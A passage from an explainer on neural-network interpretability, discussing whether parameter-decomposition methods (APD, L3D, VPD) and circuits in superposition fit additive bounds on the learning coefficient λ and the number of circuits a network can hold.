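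We can only conjecture whether trained networks meet these conditions. One problem is that the components may have too many parameters to serve as coordinates. Specifying a VPD subcomponent takes 1,535 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,839 in one of the larger matrices. The roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use therefore take 15 to 38 million numbers, while the matrices they describe contain 28 million. If the total is above 28 million, the subcomponents can't all vary independently. The comparison also shows that a short description of each input doesn't imply a short description of the whole network, or a low λ.

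Circuits in superposition are also never completely inactive. In the example with 2,000 circuits, noise of 6 percent corresponds to a squared error of about 0.004 relative to the signal. At loss cutoffs below that level, changes to one circuit can affect inputs that use others, so additivity might hold only at cutoffs above it.

Parameter decomposition tests also cover fewer changes than λ does. They scale components down, whereas λ depends on every small change to the weights, including changes to what a component reads and writes. The papers on APD, L3D and VPD don't report learning coefficients for their components, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* speculates that a variant of the refined learning coefficient could replace rank as a measure of a component's simplicity, because rank depends on how a computation is spread over layers.

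To explain the limit on the number of circuits, Bushnaq and Mendel use something close to an addition rule. They argue that the shortest description of the large network can't be shorter than the sum of the circuits' shortest descriptions. This is plausible for unrelated circuits, but it fails for similar ones. A thousand identical circuits take little more space to describe than one, just as a module used for two tasks has the coefficient of a single module. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also cautions that its limit may not hold if circuits use each other's outputs.

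If the learning coefficients of unrelated circuits do add, λ implies a similar limit on the number of circuits. A network with N parameters has a coefficient of at most N/2. T circuits with n effective parameters each would have a total coefficient of Tn/2, so T could be at most N/n. The known constructions satisfy this limit, but that doesn't show that their coefficients add. Hand-coded networks would be a good place to check, because their circuits and the level of noise between them are known in advance.
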